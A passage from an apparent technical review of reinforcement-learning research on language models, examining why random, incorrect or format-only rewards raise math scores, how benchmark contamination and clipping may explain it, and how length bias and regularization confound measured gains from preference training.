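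Rewarding answers at random with a probability of 70%, 30% or 0.1%, instead of 50%, also raised the score by 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. When the probability was zero, the model did not change. At 0.1%, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 answers contain any reward, or roughly one group in each batch of 64 prompts. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is small in this case, so the one rewarded answer gets an advantage of +3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26. Rare rewards can therefore still cause large updates.

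By contrast, Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse with the random, incorrect and format rewards, and the two OLMo models improved substantially only with correct rewards. Size also mattered within the Qwen family. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math took over 100 steps to benefit from random rewards and gained only 4.9 points on AMC, another set of competition problems.

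### A habit the model already had

Shao and colleagues looked for a behavior that distinguishes Qwen2.5-Math-7B from the other models. Before training, 65% of its answers to MATH-500 contained Python code, although the code was not run and the model made up the output. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 28.0% of the time when they did not. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%.

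If the model's accuracy in words and in code had each stayed the same, the shift to code alone would have raised its score from 49.4% to about 59.5%, roughly half of the gain from random rewards. That estimate assumes that the problems the model had been solving in words are as easy to solve in code as those it was already solving in code. Shao and colleagues therefore tracked individual problems and found that, averaged over the different rewards, 58% of the model's net gain came from problems where it switched from words to code.

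Other experiments directly encouraged or discouraged the use of Python. Forcing every answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.4% to 64.4% but cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. The format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B when it was given only to answers without Python. Rewarding incorrect answers still helped on MATH-500 under the same restriction, so code use cannot be the whole explanation. Rewarding answers for not repeating themselves also helped. A prompt of Latin placeholder text raised the untrained model to 68.8%, which bears on the criticism that its starting score was too low.

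OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98% of its answers, but was right only 21% of the time with code and 40% without it. More code therefore does not always improve accuracy, and a random reward does not favor a style for being more accurate. It could help Qwen2.5-Math-7B by strengthening the more common style because that style was also the more accurate one in that model.

### Whether clipping supplies the signal

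Random rewards produce an expected gradient of zero unless something like clipping interferes, so Shao and colleagues proposed clipping as the cause. Their GRPO runs took eight updates on each batch of answers. Let $R$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. GRPO ignores a positive score once $R$ rises above 1.2 and a negative score once $R$ falls below 0.8. Between these limits, random positive and negative scores cancel on average. Outside them only one kind counts, which leaves an average push of

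$$\begin{cases} +\mu\,\nabla_\theta R & \text{if } R < 0.8 \\ 0 & \text{if } 0.8 \le R \le 1.2 \\ -\mu\,\nabla_\theta R & \text{if } R > 1.2 \end{cases}$$

where $\mu$ is the average positive score multiplied by how often scores are positive. Both pushes return the token towards its old probability, but they affect common and rare tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.85 would need to reach 1.02 to trigger the downward push, which is impossible, so clipping can only push it up. A token with a probability of 0.02 meets the downward push at 0.024. Over many batches, this could strengthen whatever the model already tends to write.

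To test this, Shao and colleagues turned clipping off in three ways. They deleted it from the loss, enlarged the update batch, or generated fewer answers at a time. With either of the last two changes, each set of answers produced a single update. Random rewards gave a gain of about 21 points with clipping and no reliable gain without it.

The two changes to batch size also cut the number of updates to an eighth, which confounds the test because those runs had much less training. Deleting clipping from the loss kept the number of updates the same, but the results varied widely between seeds and some runs reached high accuracy. In this setup, clipping seems to make the gain more reliable but not to be necessary for it.

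*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li et al., 2025) repeated the experiment with nearly the same settings but got different results. Runs without clipping often improved, while some runs with clipping got worse. Successful runs ended near 70% on MATH-500 however tight the clipping limit was. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens.

They also calculated that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the part that upper clipping changes. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because it compares the sizes of the two parts, not their averages over many updates. With random rewards, the ordinary part mostly cancels out, as it does with coin-flip labels, so its total grows only with the square root of the number of updates. An effect 17 times smaller that always acted in the same direction would catch up after about 17², or 290, updates, which is fewer than a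 300-step run makes. The runs without clipping are better evidence against Shao and colleagues' explanation.

The disagreement is unresolved. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* still attributes the gains to clipping. Chen and colleagues found that clipping made the model's outputs more predictable and removing it made them more varied, but accuracy could rise either way.

### Whether stronger models suffer less from bad rewards

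Chen and colleagues' own explanation starts from the harm that random rewards do. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct. With correct rewards, and after subtracting the group's average, the correct answers together receive $n(G-n)/G$. Random rewards reduce this total by an amount whose mean and variance are

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] = \frac{n(G-n)}{G}, \qquad \text{Var}[\text{loss}] = \frac{n(G-n)}{4G}$$

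In a group of 16 answers with eight correct, the loss averages 4 with a standard deviation of 1. With 14 correct, it averages 1.75 with a standard deviation of 0.66. A model that is usually right therefore has a smaller, less variable loss and should train more smoothly, as Chen and colleagues observed.

But the average loss equals the entire useful signal, so nothing is left to cause a systematic gain. The two formulas also give the same values for a model with two correct answers as for one with 14. Chen and colleagues point out that these models differ because the stronger one loses more by missing correct answers than by rewarding wrong ones. That may explain why training harms strong models less, but not where an improvement comes from.

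In their experiments, the effect also appeared outside Qwen2.5-Math. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training with random rewards and no clipping. That training broke down at around step 150. Runs with clipping improved similarly. QwQ-32B also improved when trained on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a harder contest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress on the same problems, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version gained less than the 7B model even on the easier set.

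Chen and colleagues conclude that contamination (test problems in a model's training data) cannot account for these results, but their choice of models weakens this conclusion. They acknowledge that the base model and the teacher of R1-Distill-Llama-8B both show contamination on MATH-500, and QwQ comes from the developers of Qwen.

### Test problems in the pretraining data

The evidence for contamination comes from a test in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025). They gave each model the first 60% of a problem and checked whether it could write the rest word for word. The last column of the table adds the gains that Shao and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

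| Benchmark | Completed exactly by Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Completed exactly by Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen's gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% | 21.4 with random rewards |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% | 10.2 with random rewards |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.4 to 4.5 with the four rewards other than the correct one |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, against 2.4% for Llama. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B could do this with even less text. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", it reproduced the rest of a question about perfect powers and correctly answered 7.

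The gains in the table are smaller where the completion rate is lower. AIME 2025 is a useful comparison because it has the same format as AIME 2024 but postdates the models' training data. Correct rewards still had a clear advantage on it. But each AIME set has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points and the smaller differences could be noise.

Even if a model can recite a problem, training may have improved its score by some means other than making it recite more. Wu and colleagues therefore wrote a program, RandomCalculation, that generates new arithmetic expressions with fractions, powers and brackets. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these with different rewards. Correct rewards produced steady gains, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement. An inverted reward, given for every wrong answer and no right one, quickly made the model worse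 at mathematics. This reward is the true counterpart of reversed preference labels, and it had the opposite effect to Shao and colleagues' incorrect reward, which produced a gain.

The experiment removes contamination, but it also changes the task. The answers in RandomCalculation are long decimals such as 8586.00036544592, and Qwen's accuracy before training falls as the expressions get longer. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that random rewards help less when the model starts out weak on the training problems, so difficulty could explain part of the contrast. A new set of ordinary competition problems, matched to MATH-500 for difficulty, would separate the effect of contamination from that of difficulty.

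*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorization inside the model. According to Mao, Yu and colleagues in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), the study altered individual neurons and copied activations from one run of the model into another to find out which layers matter. It concludes that middle layers retrieve memorized answers and later layers adapt to those answers. For these tests, the study chose questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and treated them all as leaked. Some answers would go from wrong to right through better formatting or chance, so the method partly assumes what it sets out to explain. The study also found smaller gains on LiveMathBench, which it tentatively attributes to formatting or unused ability.

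### The same answers and rewards for two learners

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, argue that the starting checkpoint matters in a way that clipping and contamination don't explain. They used two of the released training checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, a later stage with more carefully selected and task-focused text. They tested the models on newly generated school arithmetic problems.

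Each checkpoint generated a set of answers, and coin flips decided the rewards. Both checkpoints then trained on the same answers with the same rewards for 500 updates in each of 16 paired runs.

| Checkpoint that wrote the answers | Checkpoint that learned | Accuracy before | Best of 16 runs | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
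| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more on average from either set of answers. Chen and colleagues' theory alone cannot explain this difference, because both learners had the same number of wrong answers rewarded by chance. Memorized test answers are also an unlikely explanation because the problems were new, although OLMo-2 had probably seen many similar ones.

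In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced each training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem, show the reasoning and put the number on a final line. The accuracy of a checkpoint from later in mid-training rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on real problems. When the whole prompt consisted of random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in all 32 runs. The model could therefore improve without real questions, but only if the prompt indicated the kind of task. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

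Mao and colleagues say this training brings out "dormant capability". They acknowledge that this capability may be shallow, such as a way of writing answers that makes correct ones more reliable. The instruction that made the difference also specifies the answer format, so better formatting plausibly accounts for part of the gain. Training with a format reward on the same prompts would help measure how much.

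### The best run and the average run

The best run, at 80.0% in the table, gained 66.5 points, but the mean gain over all 16 runs is 4.5, so the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points each on average. Someone who saw only the best run would conclude that random rewards can teach arithmetic, but repeating the experiment once would most likely show almost no gain.

Comparing only the best runs also gives the wrong ranking. By that measure, the pretraining checkpoint's answers look like better training data for the mid-training checkpoint than its own answers (80.0% against 57.0%), but the mean gain from its own answers was three times as large.

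The same calculation, leaving out the best run on each side, weakens half of the evidence about the two learners. With the pretraining checkpoint's answers, the mid-training checkpoint gained about 0.4 points and the pretraining checkpoint about 0.2, so the difference between them depends almost entirely on one run. With the mid-training checkpoint's answers, they gained 11.7 and 2.3 points respectively, so that difference is much firmer.

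Choosing the best run also invalidates the control. Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, because training would be the same with any checker. The proof requires that nobody use correct answers to select a run or decide when to stop training. Picking the most accurate of 16 runs requires an answer key, so the chosen model has benefited from information that its rewards did not contain.

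For this reason, Mao and colleagues define their measure of a checkpoint's potential as an average:

$$\Delta_{\text{rand}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{score after random-reward training}\big] - \text{score before}$$

Training with random rewards has been proposed as a probe, a test of what a model can nearly do. The usual kind of probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, and it may learn the task from its training labels instead of revealing what the model knows. Random rewards avoid this problem.

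In one experiment, OLMo-2 checkpoints were trained on fresh answers from the model being trained, once with correct rewards and once with random rewards. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither reward helped. At the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards gave a mean gain of 79.5 points and random rewards gave 4.3. Early in mid-training, random rewards gave a mean gain of 26.8 points, but all or nearly all of it came from four of the eight runs, which reached 59.0% to 77.5%.

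Mao and colleagues describe this as a progression from a dormant stage to a receptive one and then an autodidactic (self-taught) one. The autodidactic stage is not stable. Across 12 mid-training checkpoints, the mean gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points and exceeded 10 at only three. SmolLM2-1.7B, a smaller open model, did not reach the autodidactic stage at any checkpoint they tested.

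### What follows for the gain from correct rewards

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points over its starting checkpoint when trained with correct rewards and 21.4 points when trained with random ones. The 7.7-point difference is evidence that correctness mattered in this experiment, but most of the gain would have appeared without it. The two runs may still have gained the 21.4 points they share in different ways.

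Shao and colleagues' data suggest that random and correct rewards raised scores in different ways. After 150 steps, the model with random rewards used code on 82% of the MATH-500 problems, up from 65%. The model with correct rewards used code on only 47%, because its use of code first rose and then fell as it became more accurate when reasoning in words. Correct rewards also still raised accuracy when answers containing Python earned no reward. Two runs that reach similar scores in different ways may get different results on another test, as seems to have happened on AIME 2025.

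The share of a gain that random rewards reproduce also varies greatly between models. On MATH-500 it was 74% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and on generated arithmetic it was about 5% for OLMo-2 at the end of pretraining. In Chaudhry's counting task, random rewards made the model worse. None of these figures describes RLVR in general, so a random-reward control on one model cannot show whether a gain on another came from the reward signal.

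Partly wrong rewards depend on the model too. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in reward checkers. If a checker passes wrong answers at a rate $\rho^+$ and fails correct ones at a rate $\rho^-$, the useful signal shrinks by the factor

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

When both rates equal $\varepsilon$, this is the same $1 - 2\varepsilon$ that applies to flipped preference labels. In one study they cite, Qwen2.5-7B reached 75.9% on MATH-500 with clean rewards and 72.0% with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, which reduces the signal to a fifth of its full strength. At 50% the model learned nothing, as the formula predicts. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where the formula predicts only slower learning.

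Methods that train with few or no correct answers are especially open to this problem, because a gain on Qwen can look like proof that the new signal works. Shao and colleagues tested two such methods on other models. One rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer on the test questions, and the other trains on a single problem with a correct label. Both worked well on Qwen models, but with few exceptions neither helped Llama or OLMo. *Spurious Rewards* recommends running random or otherwise uninformative rewards as a standard control on several model families.

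Models with different names count as separate families here only if they don't share training data. QwQ therefore adds little to a test on Qwen, and a Llama model trained on a contaminated teacher's outputs may have learned benchmark answers from them. An uncontaminated test needs problems written after the models' training data was collected, ideally similar in type and difficulty to the originals and more numerous than AIME's.

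The control also has to use the same training prompts as the real run. Mao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Clay and colleagues in which random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when it trained on mathematics problems. With prompts from WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, random rewards barely changed its MATH score and lowered its AMC score.

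## Analyses of length, format and regularization

Training with random rewards shows how much of a gain depends on an informative reward, but a reward can be informative about something as simple as length. To test for such a shortcut, researchers either compare outputs of equal length or style after ordinary training, or train on a reward that contains only the suspected shortcut. Neither test requires changing the preference labels.

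### Sorting outputs by length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues used both methods in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). They trained Llama-7B with PPO on three datasets: human comparisons of answers from WebGPT, StackExchange answers ranked by upvotes (Stack), and conversations with machine-made preferences (RLCD). PPO lengthened the outputs on all three datasets, and on WebGPT the average rose from 100 tokens to 230.

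To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they sorted outputs by length into 20-token buckets. In each bucket, they subtracted the average reward-model score before PPO from the average after it. They averaged these differences, weighting each bucket by the number of outputs it held from both models. This average is the non-length reward gain, and dividing it by the total gain gives the non-length share.

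A hypothetical example with two buckets and 100 outputs per model shows the calculation.

| Bucket | Outputs before PPO | Outputs after PPO | Average reward before | Average reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90 | 30 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Long | 10 | 70 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The overall average rises from 0.10 to 0.83, a gain of 0.73. The short bucket holds 120 of the 200 outputs and the long one 80, so the non-length gain is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16, or 22% of the total. The other 0.57 comes from moving 60 outputs from the short bucket to the long one. When both models supply the same number of outputs, the split is exact:

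$$\Delta R = \underbrace{\sum_b \bar{w}_b\,(r_b^{\text{after}} - r_b^{\text{before}})}_{\text{non-length gain}} + \underbrace{\sum_b (w_b^{\text{after}} - w_b^{\text{before}})\,\bar{r}_b}_{\text{shift between lengths}}$$

Here $w_b$ is the share of a model's outputs in bucket $b$, $r_b$ is the average reward of the outputs in that bucket, and a bar marks the mean of the values before and after training.

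| Dataset | Total reward gain | Non-length gain | Non-length share | Share with a stronger KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% | 56.5% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% | 19.1% |

The 2% figure for WebGPT is less reliable than it looks because the outputs before and after PPO overlapped little in length. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the KL penalty tripled, which kept the lengths closer together. On Stack, the starting checkpoint's outputs were already close to the length limit, so PPO could gain less by making them longer.

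The length buckets also aren't matched by prompt. A model may write long answers only to hard questions before training but write them to easy ones afterwards, in which case the long bucket compares answers to different questions. The scores come from a reward model whose output had a correlation of 0.72 with length on WebGPT, and people might have rated the answers differently.

### A reward that only counts tokens

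For the second test, Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

which is highest when an answer has exactly $L$ tokens. They set $L$ to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of simulated annotators, built on language models, then compared each run's outputs with the starting checkpoint's on 500 prompts per dataset. The table gives win rates, with average length in tokens in brackets.

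| Run | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of 8 samples, no training | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward came within 2 points of ordinary PPO on every dataset, and 2 points is about the standard error of a single win rate. These annotators could not detect any effect of what the reward models had learned about preferences beyond length.

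Length alone doesn't explain the win rates, though. On WebGPT, the length-only run added 18 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight samples added 41 tokens and won 48%. Training must have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect the KL penalty caused this change, because it discourages repetitive padding and may have pushed the model towards more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, the gain on RLCD almost disappeared.

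Another of their runs supports the same conclusion. When they rescaled the rewards during PPO on WebGPT, answers averaged 128 tokens and won 49% of comparisons against ordinary PPO's answers, which averaged 230. The starting checkpoint won 42%. Length accounted for nearly all of the rise in reward on this dataset, but most of the rise in win rate remained when most of the extra length was removed.

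The same design also works for format. Format-only rewards reproduced about half of the gain in Shao and colleagues' MATH-500 runs and about half of the gain in sampled accuracy that Chaudhry reported.

### Length-controlled win rates

Since 2024, many studies have corrected for length in the evaluation itself. The corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores in earlier comparisons come from a method by Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. They fit a regression to the judge's verdicts, in which the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer to the baseline's is

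$$\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{\psi\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

Here $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction. The corrected win rate is the average prediction over 805 instructions with the length term set to zero. If $\theta = -0.5$, $\phi = 1$, the instruction term is zero and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer, the predicted win rate is 56.5% before the correction and 37.8% after it.

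GPT-4 Turbo's uncorrected win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether it was asked to be concise or detailed. Correcting for length narrowed the range to 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, the correction also raised the correlation between win rates and Chatbot Arena rankings, which are based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for this difference is modest (p = 0.07). Open models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback lost the most places in the ranking after the correction, which suggests that length had inflated some of their gains.

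The correction relies on comparisons between answers of similar length. If a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, the data contain no such comparisons and the regression has to extrapolate. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises this concern about one of its own runs, which added 1,883 characters to the average answer.

Matching answers directly on length avoids the extrapolation but discards data. *reWordBench* (2025) compared models trained or sampled with two reward models, and kept only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by at most three tokens. That left 100 to 250 pairs per setting. The new reward model's answers still won 52% to 58% of the comparisons, but with so few pairs, 52% is indistinguishable from a tie.

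In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) left the test model's answers unchanged and compared each with a reference answer of similar length. They tested the Tülu 2 models at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, before and after DPO. With these references, DPO still raised the win rate, but by less than on ordinary AlpacaEval.

### Taking length out of the reward

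Reward models can learn to favour longer answers without anyone intending it. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), an ordinary reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.533 with length, although the training data did not explicitly favour longer answers.

In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict the reward from length alone. They then trained the reward model to rank pairs correctly while keeping its scores uncorrelated with that prediction. The fitted curve rose steeply for short answers and flattened for long ones, so a fixed penalty per token would have corrected the bias poorly.

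Their DPO test is a useful control because only the labels differ. They relabelled the same 8,000 pairs with each reward model and trained with the same settings. The debiased labels gave a higher length-controlled win rate and shorter answers. Overall accuracy on preference pairs would have been misleading, since always choosing the longer answer is right on 58% of their test pairs.

Some large gains occur with almost no change in average length. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO with a reward model doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. A version that rescales rewards by relative length raised the score from 77.2 to 92.8 with answers averaging 1,178 tokens. Greater average length can't explain that 15.6-point gain, but better formatting could, because the comparison is with the starting checkpoint.

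Removing length from the reward can also change other behavior. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using GRPO with length penalties of increasing strength, running four seeds for each. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, but it also raised the model's stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, from 56% to 41%. The same training without a penalty left confidence and accuracy near their starting values. Comparing a penalized run with the original therefore doesn't isolate the effect of length. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published bias corrections, and none reported enough to rule out such a side effect.

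There is less evidence for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), by the company DatologyAI, compared three pairs of models that differed only in how the company had selected their training data. At equal output length, the models with curated data were right 17.55 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 13.33 to 21.77), so length did not explain their advantage. The experiment doesn't test preference optimization, and the paper notes that nobody has run a clean counterpart to the length-only reward on such models. It also makes no equal-length comparison when two models' output lengths hardly overlap. This rule excluded one pair, in which only 2.2% of the wordier model's answers fell within the other's usual length range.

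### When people want the longer answer

All of these corrections discount any gain that comes from extra length, even when the extra text is useful. If preference labels teach a model to add a missing step or a needed warning, the added text is the improvement, and holding length fixed removes it from the measured gain. Dubois and colleagues call length an undesirable mediator, meaning an unwanted route by which training affects the judge. A regression can estimate how much of the gain comes through length, but not whether that part of the gain is unwanted.

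Hu and colleagues tested what influenced the judge's choices. GPT-4's original answer beat versions that repeated it three times or padded it with loosely related detail, but it lost to the answer GPT-4 gave when asked to be thorough. A prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised Llama 3 70B's win rate on AlpacaEval from 34.3% to 56.5% without any training. This suggests another low-compute control for a preference run: prompting the starting checkpoint to write in the trained model's style.

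The relationship between length and score also depends on which answers a study compares. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question scored higher with all six judges, with median correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. Yet one family of models wrote answers 2.3 times as long as another's and scored no better on average (0.868 against 0.875). Longer answers to the same question usually covered more of the marking criteria, whereas the family with longer answers often just used more words to cover the same criteria.

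People's preferences are hard to separate from length too. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), practising lawyers compared legal documents that a model had written to different standards. The better document was the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. The researchers then had the model rewrite the weaker document to be the longer one, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 such pairs. Their preference for the better document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

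The study splits these figures much as the reversed-label formulas split a DPO gain. It attributes half the difference between the two win rates, 13.3 points, to length. The average of the two win rates is 7.0 points above 50%, and the study attributes this part to everything else. Length thus accounts for about two thirds of the original 20.3-point advantage, although the confidence interval for the remaining third runs from 5.8% to 56.5%. The researchers decline to call the length effect bias, because a longer document may contain more useful analysis and the rewriting may have improved the weaker document.

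How much the objection about length matters depends on the claim. If training on the preference labels made a model write longer responses and people prefer them, the labels caused the gain, and a run with random labels is the right test of that. Controlling for length tests the narrower claim that the labels improved something besides length.

### Restraints that SFT baselines lack

The pull towards the reference model is one of several forms of regularization that could give a preference run an advantage over an unregularized SFT baseline.

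| Restraint | What it does | How to give SFT the same |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Charges the model for moving its output distribution away from the reference | Add the penalty to the SFT loss and match the final KL divergence |
| Small learning rate | Makes each update smaller | Search the same range for SFT |
| Low-rank adapters (LoRA) | Freeze the model and train small added matrices | Use adapters of the same size in the same layers |
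| Early stopping | Keeps the checkpoint that does best on held-out data | Save as many SFT checkpoints and use the same test to choose |
| Added likelihood term | Adds an SFT loss, which keeps chosen or sampled answers probable | Run SFT on those answers alone |
| Weight averaging | Averages the weights of several checkpoints or runs | Average the same number of SFT checkpoints or runs |

The KL penalty pulls a model towards its starting checkpoint. It can't lift the model above that checkpoint, because the pull is zero there, so it can only limit the damage that other training does. The penalty is therefore a more plausible explanation for a preference-optimized model's lead over an SFT model than for its gain over the starting checkpoint. In Geng and colleagues' first test, for example, SFT on weak answers lowered Llama 8B's average by 7.8 points, so an SFT run that barely changed the model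 would have scored much higher.

An added likelihood term can also anchor the model. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that adds SFT on the base model's own samples to the DPO loss to limit over-optimization. If the base model is also the starting checkpoint, SFT on its samples has no effect on average at first, then resists drift away from that checkpoint.

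Testing this explanation takes two control runs, both with every restraint from the preference run. One does SFT on the chosen answers, and the other is the random-label run. In the earlier hypothetical example, DPO scored 60, SFT 56, the random-label run 51 and the starting checkpoint 50. If SFT with the same restraints reached 59, the restraints could account for three of DPO's four points over SFT. The random-label score would still show that restraints and extra updates alone gain little over the starting checkpoint.

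A KL penalty with the same coefficient can restrain training by different amounts under an SFT loss and a preference loss, so it is better to match the resulting divergence than the coefficient. Learning rates can also differ widely. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* used $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for SFT and $10^{-6}$ for DPO, and applied weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, only to DPO. These differences do not affect its main comparisons, which are all between versions of DPO.

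### Random labels that raised accuracy

That study also contains a case in which labels without information seemed to help. Its extra labels, which record which of two preferences is stronger, set a margin in the DPO loss. If $g_s$ is the DPO gap for the stronger preference and $g_w$ the gap for the weaker one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(g_s - \text{clip}(g_w)\big)$$

where clipping keeps the margin between zero and a fixed maximum. The weaker pair only sets the margin, and the model trains on the stronger pair alone. One variant compares every preference with two weaker ones ("iterative"), and the other draws the comparisons at random. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3B with informative labels.

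| Method | Accuracy on test pairs | Win rate against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | – |
| Iterative variant | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| Random variant | 71.1% | 62.4% |

The researchers then flipped each extra label with a probability of 50%, which removes all information about strength. Win rates fell for both variants, so the extra labels had contributed to output quality. Accuracy also fell slightly for the random variant but rose slightly for the iterative one. The researchers attribute the rise to a "regularizing effect" that reduces overfitting to weak preferences.

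The iterative variant's 8.8-point lead in accuracy over ordinary DPO therefore did not depend on informative strength labels. The study concludes that the lead may come mainly from how the variant samples its comparisons. The variant trains on twice as many examples as ordinary DPO, but extra training is a less likely cause because a second epoch made the baselines worse on most measures.

Regularization could plausibly explain the rise, but flipping a label also changes which pair the model trains on. With half the labels flipped, weak preferences replace strong ones more often, and the iterative variant is most accurate on weak preferences. Another experiment mostly flipped labels on nearly tied pairs. As this noise increased, the iterative variant's accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.3%, while its win rate stayed between 54% and 56%. A run with correct labels and more conventional regularization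 would help separate the two explanations.

### Averaging and early stopping for SFT

Few published experiments apply weight averaging or early stopping to the SFT baseline before comparing it with preference optimization, though early stopping is slightly better covered. When Sharma and colleagues kept the best SFT checkpoint, their SFT runs on GPT-4's answers equalled or beat DPO. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) kept the best checkpoint for both methods with GPT-2 Medium, and DPO still led by 0.668 to 0.631 on helpfulness and 0.645 to 0.625 on harmlessness.

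Papers use model averaging more often as part of a method than as a control. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) merges models within repeated rounds of DPO, and *Balanced Actor Initialization* (2025) averages two SFT models and starts reinforcement learning from the result. If such a method beats a single SFT model, averaging may account for some of the gain.

The closest experiments merge models trained on different tasks. In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, combining the weight changes for helpfulness and harmlessness lowered the SFT model's scores by 0.110 and 0.102, and the DPO model's by 0.027 and 0.026. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) found a smaller difference with plain averaging across tasks, where SFT models lost 22% of their performance and models trained with reinforcement learning lost 17%. These results concern interference between tasks. Averaging several SFT runs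 on the same chosen answers could still improve performance, because their weight changes share a direction and much of their random variation would cancel.

Weight averaging needs its own control because any small change to the weights can change a score. *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (2026) compared a merged model with copies of the original that had received random noise of similar size. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the original scored 64.3%, the noisy copy 65.7% and the merged model 72.6%, so noise alone reproduced about a sixth of the gain.

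## Re-evaluations of published gains

A published gain is the difference between two scores, so underestimating the lower one can produce a gain by itself. Researchers sometimes underestimate the starting checkpoint, for example by using an unsuitable prompt, which makes almost any training look useful. They also sometimes tune an older method less carefully than their own, which makes a new loss look better than it is. Checking the starting checkpoint's score only requires re-evaluating existing models, but checking the older method's score requires retraining a model with that method.

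### Seven papers on reinforcement learning

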